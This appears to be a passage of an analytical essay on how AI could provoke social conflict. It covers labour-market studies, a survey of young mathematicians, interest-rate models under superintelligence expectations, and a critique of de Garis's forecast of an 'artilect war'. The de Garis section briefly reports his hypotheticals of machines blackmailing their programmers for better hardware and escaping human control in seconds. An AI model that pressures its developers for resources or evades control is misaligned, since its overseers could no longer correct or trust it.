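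Besides the machines, a poor harvest and revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the unrest, and parishes close to the first riot were more likely to riot too. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire. The army ended it, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The rioters may still have held back new technology. *Rage Against the Machines*, a discussion paper that was an earlier version of the study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, though the abstract of the published article does not repeat this.

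The threshing machine dates from 1786, 44 years before the riots, and it spread slowly until prices fell after 1810. Slow absorption of the kind Hanson described therefore does not guarantee peace. But Caprettini and Voth stress that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare. Later machines gradually replaced telephone operators and secretaries, who were a small part of the workforce. In 1830, threshing machines took work from the largest group of workers in most English counties, all in the same season.

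### Employment in exposed occupations

No comparable loss had happened by the end of 2026, but there were signs of a smaller one. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, quoted the forecast and tested it on monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed, while employment among more experienced workers had not fallen.

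*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarises their August 2026 revision, which uses a somewhat different measure. That measure rose from 15% to 19% in a year. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated where AI does the task rather than assisting the worker. They also fell on young people in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment grew among experienced workers whose skill comes from practice. Vinge's ladder seems to work differently from how he imagined it. AI has reached high-level occupations, but within each it affects beginners first. However, *New report claims older, more educated tech workers* (Hale, 2026) reports that in California the more senior and better educated technology workers are suffering most.

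The Stanford economists are cautious about what caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

Other researchers disagree about whether unemployment itself has risen. EIG (2025), a Washington think tank, found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. By November 2026 Kaymak, in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), found that it had risen faster among the most exposed, especially the young. People in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs any faster. Fairlie and Wu, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among new American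 graduates between June and August 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. These figures cover all new graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a problem confined to a few occupations could be too small to show up.

Nearly everyone agrees that the effect on the whole economy is small. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, attribute most of the fall in young workers' employment to young people who never move from outside the workforce into a first job. The Dallas Fed calculated in January 2026 that national unemployment would be only 0.1 percentage points higher even if every lost job had left someone unemployed. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the decline in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI. The California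 Policy Lab (2026), which tracks unemployment claims monthly, found no statewide rise in claims from AI-exposed jobs up to May.

Asking workers directly gives a similar result. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said they had, and 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023 (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people whom US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

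A drop in entry-level hiring is also unlikely to start a protest movement. The labourers of 1830 lived in the same village as the machine and the farmer who had bought it. A graduate who has sent out two hundred applications doesn't know which would have succeeded without AI, so she may blame the economy or herself, and she has no colleagues to march with.

### Protest and the case of the mathematicians

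The workers who have fought hardest over automation already had unions. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, with AI among the main issues, and both groups won limits on its use. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. All three strikes were contract disputes by people who still had jobs, and all ended in agreements.

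Mathematicians are a better test of Vinge's forecast, since few jobs are more high-level. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had only meant to collect opinions for a letter to their own department, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions. One question, reproduced in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), asked about the probability of continuing in academic mathematics, and almost 70% said it had fallen. More than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation, and 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

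People who are worried are more likely to pass on such a questionnaire and to fill it in, so the true proportions may be lower. But they were probably rising, because the answers came in before November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. DeepTech notes that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove it around 2050. An Italian who had worked on the problem alone for almost twelve years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript. He lost no salary, but being first is much of what a mathematician works for, and he could no longer be first.

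The survey is also relevant to Finney's idea of shear. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month from modest stipends. They were afraid of falling behind in the competition to publish. Finney had expected reluctant people to hold off, but here competition forces them to keep up with the enthusiasts. This may prevent a split between the two groups while causing a good deal of private resentment.

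So far mathematicians have organised through writing. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, tells students that mathematics is a human practice and rejects the idea that society should divide its resources according to who or what produces the most theorems. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invited colleagues to publish their views along with their economic position, reasonably suspecting that tenured professors and temporary lecturers see the matter differently.

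Many of the young will leave, some because of what they expect AI to do rather than anything it has yet done to their own jobs. Mathematicians who give up on a university post have traditionally gone into software or finance, much as labourers near Blackburn could go to the mills. Software is now among the occupations most exposed to AI, and according to an October Goldman Sachs memo that Wilkins cites, the effects on employment had spread to finance. If those jobs become scarce too, the riots of 1830 suggest that more of the people who would have left will stay and protest.

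## How expecting superintelligence changes saving, careers and markets

A doctoral student might leave mathematics because she thinks a machine will soon do the work. If millions of people based decisions about their pensions, mortgages and degrees on similar forecasts, they could disrupt an economy before anyone built a superintelligence, and even if no one ever did.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, discussed how expecting superintelligence would change economic behaviour in talks from 2008 and then in a popular book, *Singularity Rising* (2012). Joshua Fox, a software developer associated with the Singularity Institute, had summarised the forecast a year earlier in *Planning for the End of the Era* (2011). According to Fox, Miller expected that as the Singularity approached people would "live it up rather than investing for their retirement", and that interest rates would rise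 as a side effect.

### Saving, schooling and risk

People save for retirement because they expect to need the money later, but they won't need it if the Singularity makes everyone rich and can't use it if everyone dies. Somebody who expects either outcome before she retires would do better to spend now. If enough people think so, fewer will lend and more will want to borrow, so interest rates will rise. Elon Musk made the optimistic part of this argument in January 2026, when he predicted a universal "you can have whatever you want" income (Fortune, 2026). A person's standard of living would then no longer depend on her savings.

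Other transhumanists drew the opposite conclusion. Fox quotes Ray Kurzweil's view that investors underestimate future growth because they assume progress will continue at its present rate. That view is a reason to buy shares now, and so is Hanson's forecast that wages will fall and owners will get richer. People who live longer would also need larger pensions. Fox concluded that people who took the Singularity seriously had no common investment strategy, though he noted that the Singularity Institute's staff had no retirement savings plan.

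Miller's forecast therefore depends on an assumption about who will benefit. People have a reason to stop saving if they expect abundance for everyone, but to save more if they expect it only for owners. Believers may also do neither. Fox recalls the followers of William Miller, a preacher who predicted that the world would end on 22 October 1844. Many sold their possessions beforehand, although the money would have been useless to them too.

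Schooling involves a similar calculation. Suppose a course costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a graduate's pay by $20,000 a year. It takes ten years to pay for itself, even before interest, so it is a bad investment for anyone who expects machines to take over the job in eight. Miller later predicted that people would change careers every five years or so as jobs became redundant, according to Khan's podcast notes, *James Miller*. At that pace, only short courses would be worth the money. If people skipped long training and the machines arrived late, the country would be short of surgeons and engineers.

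Expectations about superintelligence could also change how willing people are to take physical risks. Someone who thinks she may live for centuries has more to lose in a motorcycle accident than someone who expects extinction within ten years.

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, credits Miller with the argument that AI development might slow just before an expected intelligence explosion. Investors would have little reason to put money into AI if they expected to gain or lose no more than people who never bought a share.

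Miller's *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* describes a related danger. A company that built a very capable AI could earn trillions, but it could also destroy the value of money, for example by exterminating mankind or causing a redistribution of wealth that ignored property rights. Share prices reflect only the cases in which money keeps its value. Suppose a company can build a safe system worth $100 billion, or a riskier one that has a 20% chance of killing everyone and is otherwise worth $120 billion. A small shareholder cannot affect the outcome and will have no use for money if everyone dies. She will therefore pay for shares as if the riskier system were worth the full $120 billion, and managers who want a high share price will build it.

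Hanson replied that Miller made extreme assumptions by supposing that one public company would build the whole system and remake the world overnight. He added that more than four fifths of private firms have a controlling shareholder who runs them, and that such an owner would probably consider cases in which money loses its value.

The predicted slowdown in investment has not happened, and companies have spent heavily on AI. Hanson's argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) may help to explain why. He argued that because most investment projects come without long-term property rights, companies use up any unusually high return in a race to be first. An investor who expects everyone to share the benefits of superintelligence may still want to own the company that is ahead the year before it arrives.

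### The interest-rate formula

Economists have a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, on a loan with no risk of default:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is pure impatience, or how much people prefer having something this year to next year. *δ* is the yearly chance of death or extinction, and *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

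With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, the factor that multiplies growth at 1, and no added risk, the interest rate is 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10% and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the rate rises to 13%. Ten of those points come from growth, because people who expect to be much richer want to spend some of the money early. With the factor at 2, which is also a common assumption, the rate would be 23%.

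Long-term interest rates can rise many years before superintelligence arrives. If everyone expects the boom and the danger to begin in ten years, a one-year loan still costs 3%, but the rate on a thirty-year loan averages almost 10%.

If the interest rate on a thirty-year mortgage of $300,000 rose from 3% to 13%, the monthly payment would rise from about $1,265 to $3,319. A buyer who could afford only the old payment could borrow about $114,000, so house prices would probably fall sharply. Americans who had already fixed their rate for thirty years would keep it, but most British borrowers fix theirs for five years or less, and many would soon be unable to pay.

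Governments would be in a similar position. The United States owes roughly as much as it produces in a year, so once it had replaced its old bonds with new ones at 13%, interest would take 13% of national output, or about three quarters of current federal revenue. If growth reached 10%, taxes would eventually cover the interest. But lenders would demand the higher rate as soon as they expected the growth, and in the meantime the government would have to cut spending, raise taxes or let inflation reduce the debt, all of which tend to make people angry.

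Long projects would lose the most value. At an interest rate of 3%, a payment of $1 million due in thirty years is worth about $412,000 today, and at 13% it is worth about $26,000. Few people would plant a forest or build a dam at the higher rate. Existing long-term bonds would lose value in the same proportion, and the banks that hold them would lose value too. A much smaller rise in rates helped to bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day after the bank sold bonds at a loss.

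This is the clearest way belief alone could lead to social conflict, because people could lose their homes or deposits without having any opinion about superintelligence. A few large lenders holding that belief would be enough to start it.

### Two models of the years beforehand

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this theory to transformative AI, meaning AI that either greatly accelerates growth or causes a catastrophe. They assumed that people want to keep their consumption fairly even over time and care less about a future they may not live to see. Under those assumptions, expecting either outcome raises real interest rates, so a high rate does not show whether investors expect faster growth or catastrophe. Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect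 faster growth.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, added competition between households. In his model, AI takes over human labour, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so every household tries to accumulate wealth beforehand. Because they all start equally rich and behave the same way, nobody's share changes, and the effort achieves nothing except higher interest rates. Maresca calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off.

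He ran the model with two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive. One-year interest rates rose to 9.85% with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and to 16.34% with those from the forecasting site Metaculus. When wealth had no effect on who got the AI labour, the rates were 3.05% and 3.07%. Almost the whole increase comes from competition for that labour, and it is only as believable as the assumption that people's wealth when the AI arrives will decide who owns it. A government that credibly promised to share the gains would remove most of the reason to compete.

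The model leaves out the differences in wealth that would matter most for conflict. In a real economy, a family with no savings cannot join the competition and would see richer families preparing for a future in which everything depended on ownership.

### What bond markets have done

Interest rates have not been as high as these calculations suggest they would be if investors thought superintelligence was near. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument as a forum post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They wrote that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

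The argument for trusting investors is that anyone who knew better could profit. Somebody who expected explosive growth or extinction could borrow for thirty years at a low rate and spend the money, because repayment would be either easy or unnecessary. But few lenders will lend an individual much money on those terms, and a fund that bets on higher rates can go bankrupt before other investors change their minds. Professional forecasters have expected AI advances years too late, as they did with the gold medal in mathematics, and bond traders may be no better at predicting them.

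Long-term US government bonds paid an average of about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation, which was far below a 13% real rate. Economists have since looked for smaller effects. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how bond yields (the return an investor gets by buying a bond at today's price) moved around the release of important AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

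Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple formula suggests. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi considered, the average release corresponded to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. It would be odd for investors to think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely because a better AI model had been released.

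Björkegren (2025) found reasons for caution in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. He calculated that if the effects in the first version of the study added up, the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop. He then studied 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly moved when he combined the two groups. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference depending on whether forecasters had changed their predicted date for general AI. Both studies rely on few events amid a great deal of other economic news, so the pattern could still turn out to have little to do with AI.

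If the fall in yields is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect AI to disappoint. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model, expecting AI raises interest rates to 16%. Unlike that model, the newer one allows for differences between households. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI may enrich the owners of shares and other risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

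Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron give a less dramatic explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and lenders accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra half a percentage point of yearly productivity growth would leave the debt at about 124% of national output in 2055, instead of the officially projected 172%. Congress could undo this by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s. An investor who bought bonds for this reason would be expecting AI to be useful, but not necessarily superintelligent.

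Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection to the formula that "economic growth" covers different things. If most of the growth consists of medicines that nobody can buy until 2040, borrowing today will not get anyone the medicines early, and people who want to afford them have a reason to save.

Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that superintelligence is far away. They are better evidence that Miller's side effect, a mass refusal to save, had not begun by the end of 2025, because it would have been hard to miss. But they give little reason to expect social peace. In Maresca's newer model, safe interest rates are lowest when owners of risky assets gain most and other people are worried about their income. Protest over lost jobs seems most likely under those same conditions.

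### A crash that delays the Singularity

People who spend or borrow because they expect superintelligence run the risk that it will be late. The investor Peter Thiel once asked an audience to vote on which future worried them most, according to notes on the talk in The New Atlantis. About 30% raised their hands for a Singularity that takes too long, amid laughter and applause, and Thiel suggested that this might be the most dangerous case. He recalled that Americans had once expected soaring wages and much shorter working hours. A country that ran down its savings because it expected 10% growth, and got 2%, would have debts it could not pay.

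In September 1996 Chris Hind, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked what could stop the Singularity, and joked about hiring someone to kill Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology. The neuroscientist and transhumanist Anders Sandberg replied on 2 October that Drexler's death might only attract publicity. He thought a stock-market crash was a more realistic obstacle, and set out a scenario called "House of Cards" to show how far a financial crisis might go.

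The crash could start with an earthquake in Tokyo or a computer error in Ulan Bator. Because insurance companies insure one another, one failure endangers the rest, and banks fail next. Customers lose their savings, companies dismiss workers, and people's belief that nothing can help becomes self-fulfilling. Foreign capital leaves the developing countries. Governments in rich countries spend so much on rescuing banks that they have too little left for welfare, so people form communities for protection. The state sees these communities as rivals and sends in the police and the army, which drains its resources further. The scenario ends with farming communities and neo-feudal states. Mongolia looks like a developed country by comparison, because its people are self-sufficient and good with horses.

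Research is practically impossible in such a world, since genetic engineers need purified enzymes and the Internet needs electricity. Sandberg expected this to delay the Singularity considerably, but not to prevent it for ever. His scenario does not depend on anyone believing in superintelligence or opposing it.

The financial crisis of 2008 resembled the first half of Sandberg's scenario. Lehman Brothers failed, the government rescued the insurer AIG because so many banks depended on it, and millions of people lost their jobs. The second half did not follow, partly because governments in rich countries rescued the banks and kept paying unemployment benefits. Sandberg had assumed they could not afford both. That assumption would be more plausible if interest rates had already risen sharply and governments could no longer borrow cheaply. A milder crash could delay superintelligence for some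 years by cutting off the money for data centres, giving people who wanted to stop it longer to organise.

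## De Garis's argument for a war over building superintelligence

Hugo de Garis predicted a world war late in this century over whether to build superintelligence, and he thought the war would kill billions of people.

De Garis was trying to build such machines himself. Born in Sydney in 1947, he trained in theoretical physics and earned a doctorate in Brussels. According to the encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis*, he spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Japan, where he hoped to finish an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He later directed a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University.

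De Garis used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a superintelligence on an enormous scale. *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that is the fullest short statement of his case, estimates the brain's capacity at 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second (10<sup>11</sup> neurons, with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each, at 10 bits per second). A hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom could reach 10<sup>40</sup>, a trillion trillion times as much. His argument for a war doesn't depend on these figures, since people might be just as afraid of a machine a thousand times as capable as they are.

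De Garis expected people to divide into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so as a kind of scientific religion. Terrans oppose it because artilects might decide to exterminate humanity. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

### From household robots to a first strike

The sequence in the 2008 paper starts when companies learn from neuroscience how the brain works and sell household robots that are noticeably cleverer each year. Their industry becomes the largest in the world. Owners begin to ask whether the robots will overtake them and whether anyone should set an upper limit, and the debate spreads from technical people to the general public. As the gap between robots and people narrows, political parties form around the three positions, the arguments become less polite, and alarm grows into panic. Extremists assassinate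 the heads of brain-building companies and burn or sabotage robot factories, which makes the Cosmists more determined.

Meanwhile the Terrans have been organising. They seize power in a coup against the global government that de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century, and begin a purge intended to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and have weapons and plans of their own, strike back quickly, and the war begins.

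De Garis's war would be fought between groups of people. In an interview with the journalist Bruno Bayley for Vice, he rejected the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines became really clever. His war could break out even if artilects were impossible, as long as enough people believed somebody was about to build one.

### Why the Terrans cannot wait

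The argument depends on timing, because the Terrans can stop the Cosmists with ordinary weapons only until artilects exist. A Terran who thinks persuasion is failing therefore has a reason to attack now rather than wait, even if she would much prefer not to attack at all. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. Scholars of international relations call this kind of attack preventive, though they usually mean attacks between states, and de Garis was writing about people who were neighbours.

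De Garis thought the Terrans would justify killing a few million people as a way to save billions. Suppose eight billion people are alive and a purge would kill four million. If only the number of lives counts, the purge is worthwhile when it removes a risk of extinction greater than one in two thousand. But de Garis also predicted that the Cosmists would be ready and that the war would kill billions. If it killed two billion, the Terrans could justify it only if they believed that artilects had more than a one-in-four chance of exterminating humanity and that the war would prevent this. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds. Even so, Terran leaders who foresaw such a war would have much less reason to start it. His forecast is most plausible if they mistakenly expect a quick purge, as many Europeans mistakenly expected a short war in August 1914.

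Some people hoped the Cyborgs would prevent the conflict, since nobody would have to fear artilects if everybody became one. Kurzweil's belief that humans will merge with machines is a version of this hope. In a draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) called the idea naive, saying it would work only if all of humanity made the change at the same rate. He imagined a young mother who has a piece of computing matter the size of a grain of sugar added to her baby's brain. The child looks the same but now uses about a trillionth of its mind for human thoughts. To a Terran, the mother has killed her baby and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise".

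De Garis thinks Cyborgs make war more likely in two ways. Their growing numbers alarm the Terrans, who launch their first strike earlier as a result. The Terrans also become more paranoid because nobody can recognise a Cyborg from a distance. In the draft, they resort to scanning the brains of people who want to leave the Earth.

### From an asteroid colony to a world coup

The Extropians heard about the theory in August 1997, when de Garis gave an interview to *Wired*. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised it for their list. In his summary, the Terrans dominate the Earth, so the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects there. The Terrans pursue them "with intent to destroy", and the Cosmists have to develop weapons as fast as they can. Finney contrasted this with the forecast of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines in space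 but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time. Finney also noted that de Garis, who was then working towards a brain of a million neurons, still had a long way to go.

In the 2001 draft, De Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans in the end, because fear is a powerful emotion. They would tolerate clever machines until something went badly wrong, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers for better hardware. The United Nations would then try to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries would refuse (he suggested Japan, which might depend on selling robots), but embargoes and further accidents would eventually persuade them to accept the ban.

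The Cosmists who refused to give up would form a secret society and settle a few hundred people on an asteroid under the guise of a mining company or a religious order. When the Terrans found out, the colonists would threaten the Earth with a weapon such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroy brains. De Garis labelled everything from the Cosmists' response onwards speculation.

By 2008 de Garis had dropped the asteroid from his scenario. In this version, the Terrans take over a world government by coup, and the purge and the war start on Earth. It is simpler than the earlier versions but explains less. If most people are Terrans, as de Garis had expected in 2001, they can pass a ban without a coup. The earlier versions also gave each side its own territory and weapons, which a large war normally requires. In the United States, for example, the dispute over slavery became a war that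 killed some 700,000 people after seven states had formed their own government and begun to raise an army. It is harder to see how Cosmists and Terrans living in the same streets would fight a world war, though they could certainly murder one another.

### The argument as a list of premises

De Garis wrote that he saw no way out of the war, "so relentless is the logic", in de Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for Kurzweil's website. Set out in order, the logic needs seven premises:

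1. Machines improve slowly and visibly enough for the public to see superintelligence coming.
2. People divide into large camps for and against building it.
3. The camps cannot find a compromise.
4. The Terrans conclude that they can stop the Cosmists by force now but not later.
5. Enough Terrans are willing and able to kill on a large scale.
6. The Cosmists are strong enough to turn the attack into a major war.
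7. A major war at that date kills billions.

The public has begun to expect superintelligence (premise 1), several decades before de Garis's predicted war. In the 2001 draft he predicted that people would treat the first talking machines as amusing toys and joke about their limitations, then become uneasy as each new model understood more. This fairly describes how people have reacted to chatbots since 2022. He wrongly expected engineers to build such machines by using nanotechnology to learn how the brain works, and his bet in the essay that the debate would be on everyone's mind "within a few years" was about twenty years too early. He also admitted that he was assuming gradual progress. If machines could improve themselves after only a few discoveries, he wrote, they might escape human control in seconds and the debate would be irrelevant.

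The claim that no compromise is possible (3) is much weaker. De Garis told Bayley that the choice was binary, between building artilects and not building them. But a government can also set a ceiling on machine intelligence, require proof of safety first, or wait. De Garis himself favoured waiting, with work on artificial brains continuing for thirty or forty years, because household robots would be so useful, before humanity decided. His favourite comparison, the struggle between capitalism and communism, doesn't help him much either. That struggle led to terrible wars, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and most rich countries settled on private ownership combined with high taxes and public services.

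Having limited time to act (4) is a reason to act soon, but the Terrans could also do that through lobbying, strikes and treaties. In the 2001 draft these methods succeed, and probably every country adopts Terran policies. A war that killed millions of people might also only delay superintelligence. De Garis thought that if the Terrans won, a new generation of Cosmists would try again a few decades later, and that this might repeat until the Cosmists prevailed.

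It is also unclear where the Terrans would get an army (5). De Garis expected Cosmism to be entrenched in the American and Chinese defence ministries, because neither country could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. The Terrans would then start with the world's two strongest militaries against them. A coup might solve the problem if enough soldiers changed sides, but de Garis did not explain why they would. The same rivalry makes a global government by mid-century implausible. The Cosmists could plausibly hit back (6) with this military support, but their strength would also give the Terrans less reason to attack.

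### Lecture votes and readiness to kill

De Garis's evidence that people would divide into large camps came from his lectures. At the end he usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. Instead the votes were around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, and he concluded that such an even division would make the conflict more bitter.

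The votes show that some people will accept a risk of human extinction when a lecturer asks them. De Garis gave no audience sizes, but if about a hundred people voted each time, an evenly divided population would produce results between 40/60 and 60/40 by chance alone. He may well have been right about people who attend talks on artificial brains, but they are more interested in the subject than most, and they had just spent an hour listening to De Garis, who described artilects as gods.

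The votes are almost no evidence of readiness to kill. People risked nothing by raising a hand, and the machines in question were decades away. De Garis also reported that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent". He called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. A hundred people torn between the two answers can produce the same result as fifty fanatics on each side, but they are much less likely to take up arms.

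Abortion in the United States is a better guide to what can happen when a country is evenly divided over life and death. For most of the past three decades, Gallup has found Americans split almost equally between "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and many opponents believe that abortion kills children. Extremists have murdered at least eleven people in attacks on clinics and doctors since 1993, which is very far from a war in a country of more than 300 million people. Most people who believe abortion is mass killing vote, march and donate money rather than turn to violence.

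### Where the billions come from

De Garis calculated the death toll (7) by extrapolating from three earlier wars. He gave 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. With 75 million as the middle estimate for the Second World War, deaths grew 75-fold in about 130 years. Another 75-fold increase over the next 130 years would give 5.6 billion deaths in the 2070s.

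Three points are too few for such a forecast, and the first is probably too low. Historians usually put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at more than 3 million. Starting from 4 million, the same method forecasts 1.4 billion deaths. De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as he gave for the First World War. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the trend line predicts. His figure for political deaths in the twentieth century also changed, from 200 million in the 2001 essay to 300 million in the 2008 paper.

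A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might nevertheless kill billions of people through famine, without any new weapon. The line cannot show whether a major war will happen, or whether Terrans and Cosmists would control the weapons if it did.

### Malcolm, Whitby and Warwick

Most early critics attacked the idea that machines would take over. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against it, called it silly and said he was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. De Garis's war could happen even if Malcolm was right about the machines, because it requires only that people believe machines could take over. That many well-educated people already took the idea seriously is, if anything, slight evidence for de Garis.

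The Sussex philosopher Blay Whitby raised a stronger objection in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), where he accused de Garis, Moravec and the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick of confusing what is possible with what is inevitable. He added that intelligence does not bring power, since the most intelligent people have never ruled human societies. Whitby was writing about robots, but this point also applies to the Cosmists, who in the 2001 draft outwit every government on Earth largely because they include some of the best minds on the planet. His point about inevitability applies too, because each of de Garis's seven premises could turn out false. If each had a generous 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true would be about 21%.

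Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, agreed with de Garis about the danger from machines. But he expected all human beings to add computers to their brains, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which would leave no Terrans to start a war. De Garis replied that people would not all change at the same rate. That seems right, but it does not follow that those who waited would want to kill those who went first. *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000) reports that the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin made a "mad scientist" remark about an experiment Warwick was planning, during a debate in Edinburgh. In 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm, and he continued to teach afterwards. Neuralink put its first brain implant in a patient in January 2024, and no movement has formed against people who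 have one. But these implants don't make anybody more intelligent, so they don't show how people would treat a neighbour with a superhuman mind.

### Geraci's reading of the book as an apocalypse

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, described de Garis's *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalyptic scenario. He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in this world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on AI, chiefly those of Moravec and Kurzweil, where minds that live for ever in machines replace slow, mortal brains. He counted de Garis among the supporting authors.

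Much of de Garis's book resembles a religious apocalypse. He calls human life "puny", describes artilects as gods, sees a "cosmic inevitability" in their rise, and puts a final war between two irreconcilable camps before the new age. But in the Book of Revelation the good side wins and the faithful are saved, whereas de Garis gives both camps strong arguments and expects enormous numbers of ordinary people to die, with no heaven afterwards. He was open about the religious element and recommended Cosmism as a faith for scientists.

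A forecast can follow a religious pattern and still be correct. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) has an apocalyptic plot in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors establish a peaceful world state. Atomic bombs were first used 31 years later, but no world state has followed. A reader in 1914 could not have judged from the plot which prediction to believe, and would have had to ask a physicist about the bombs and a historian about the world state.

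The pattern is still a reason for caution, because people enjoy stories of a last battle and repeat them even when the evidence is poor. The popularity of such a story is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Geraci distinguished the religious content of these books from the accuracy of their predictions. He was sceptical of the predictions on other grounds. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he argued that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and that the step from useful software to godlike machines is larger than its advocates admit. The second argument is somewhat weaker now that AI has improved.

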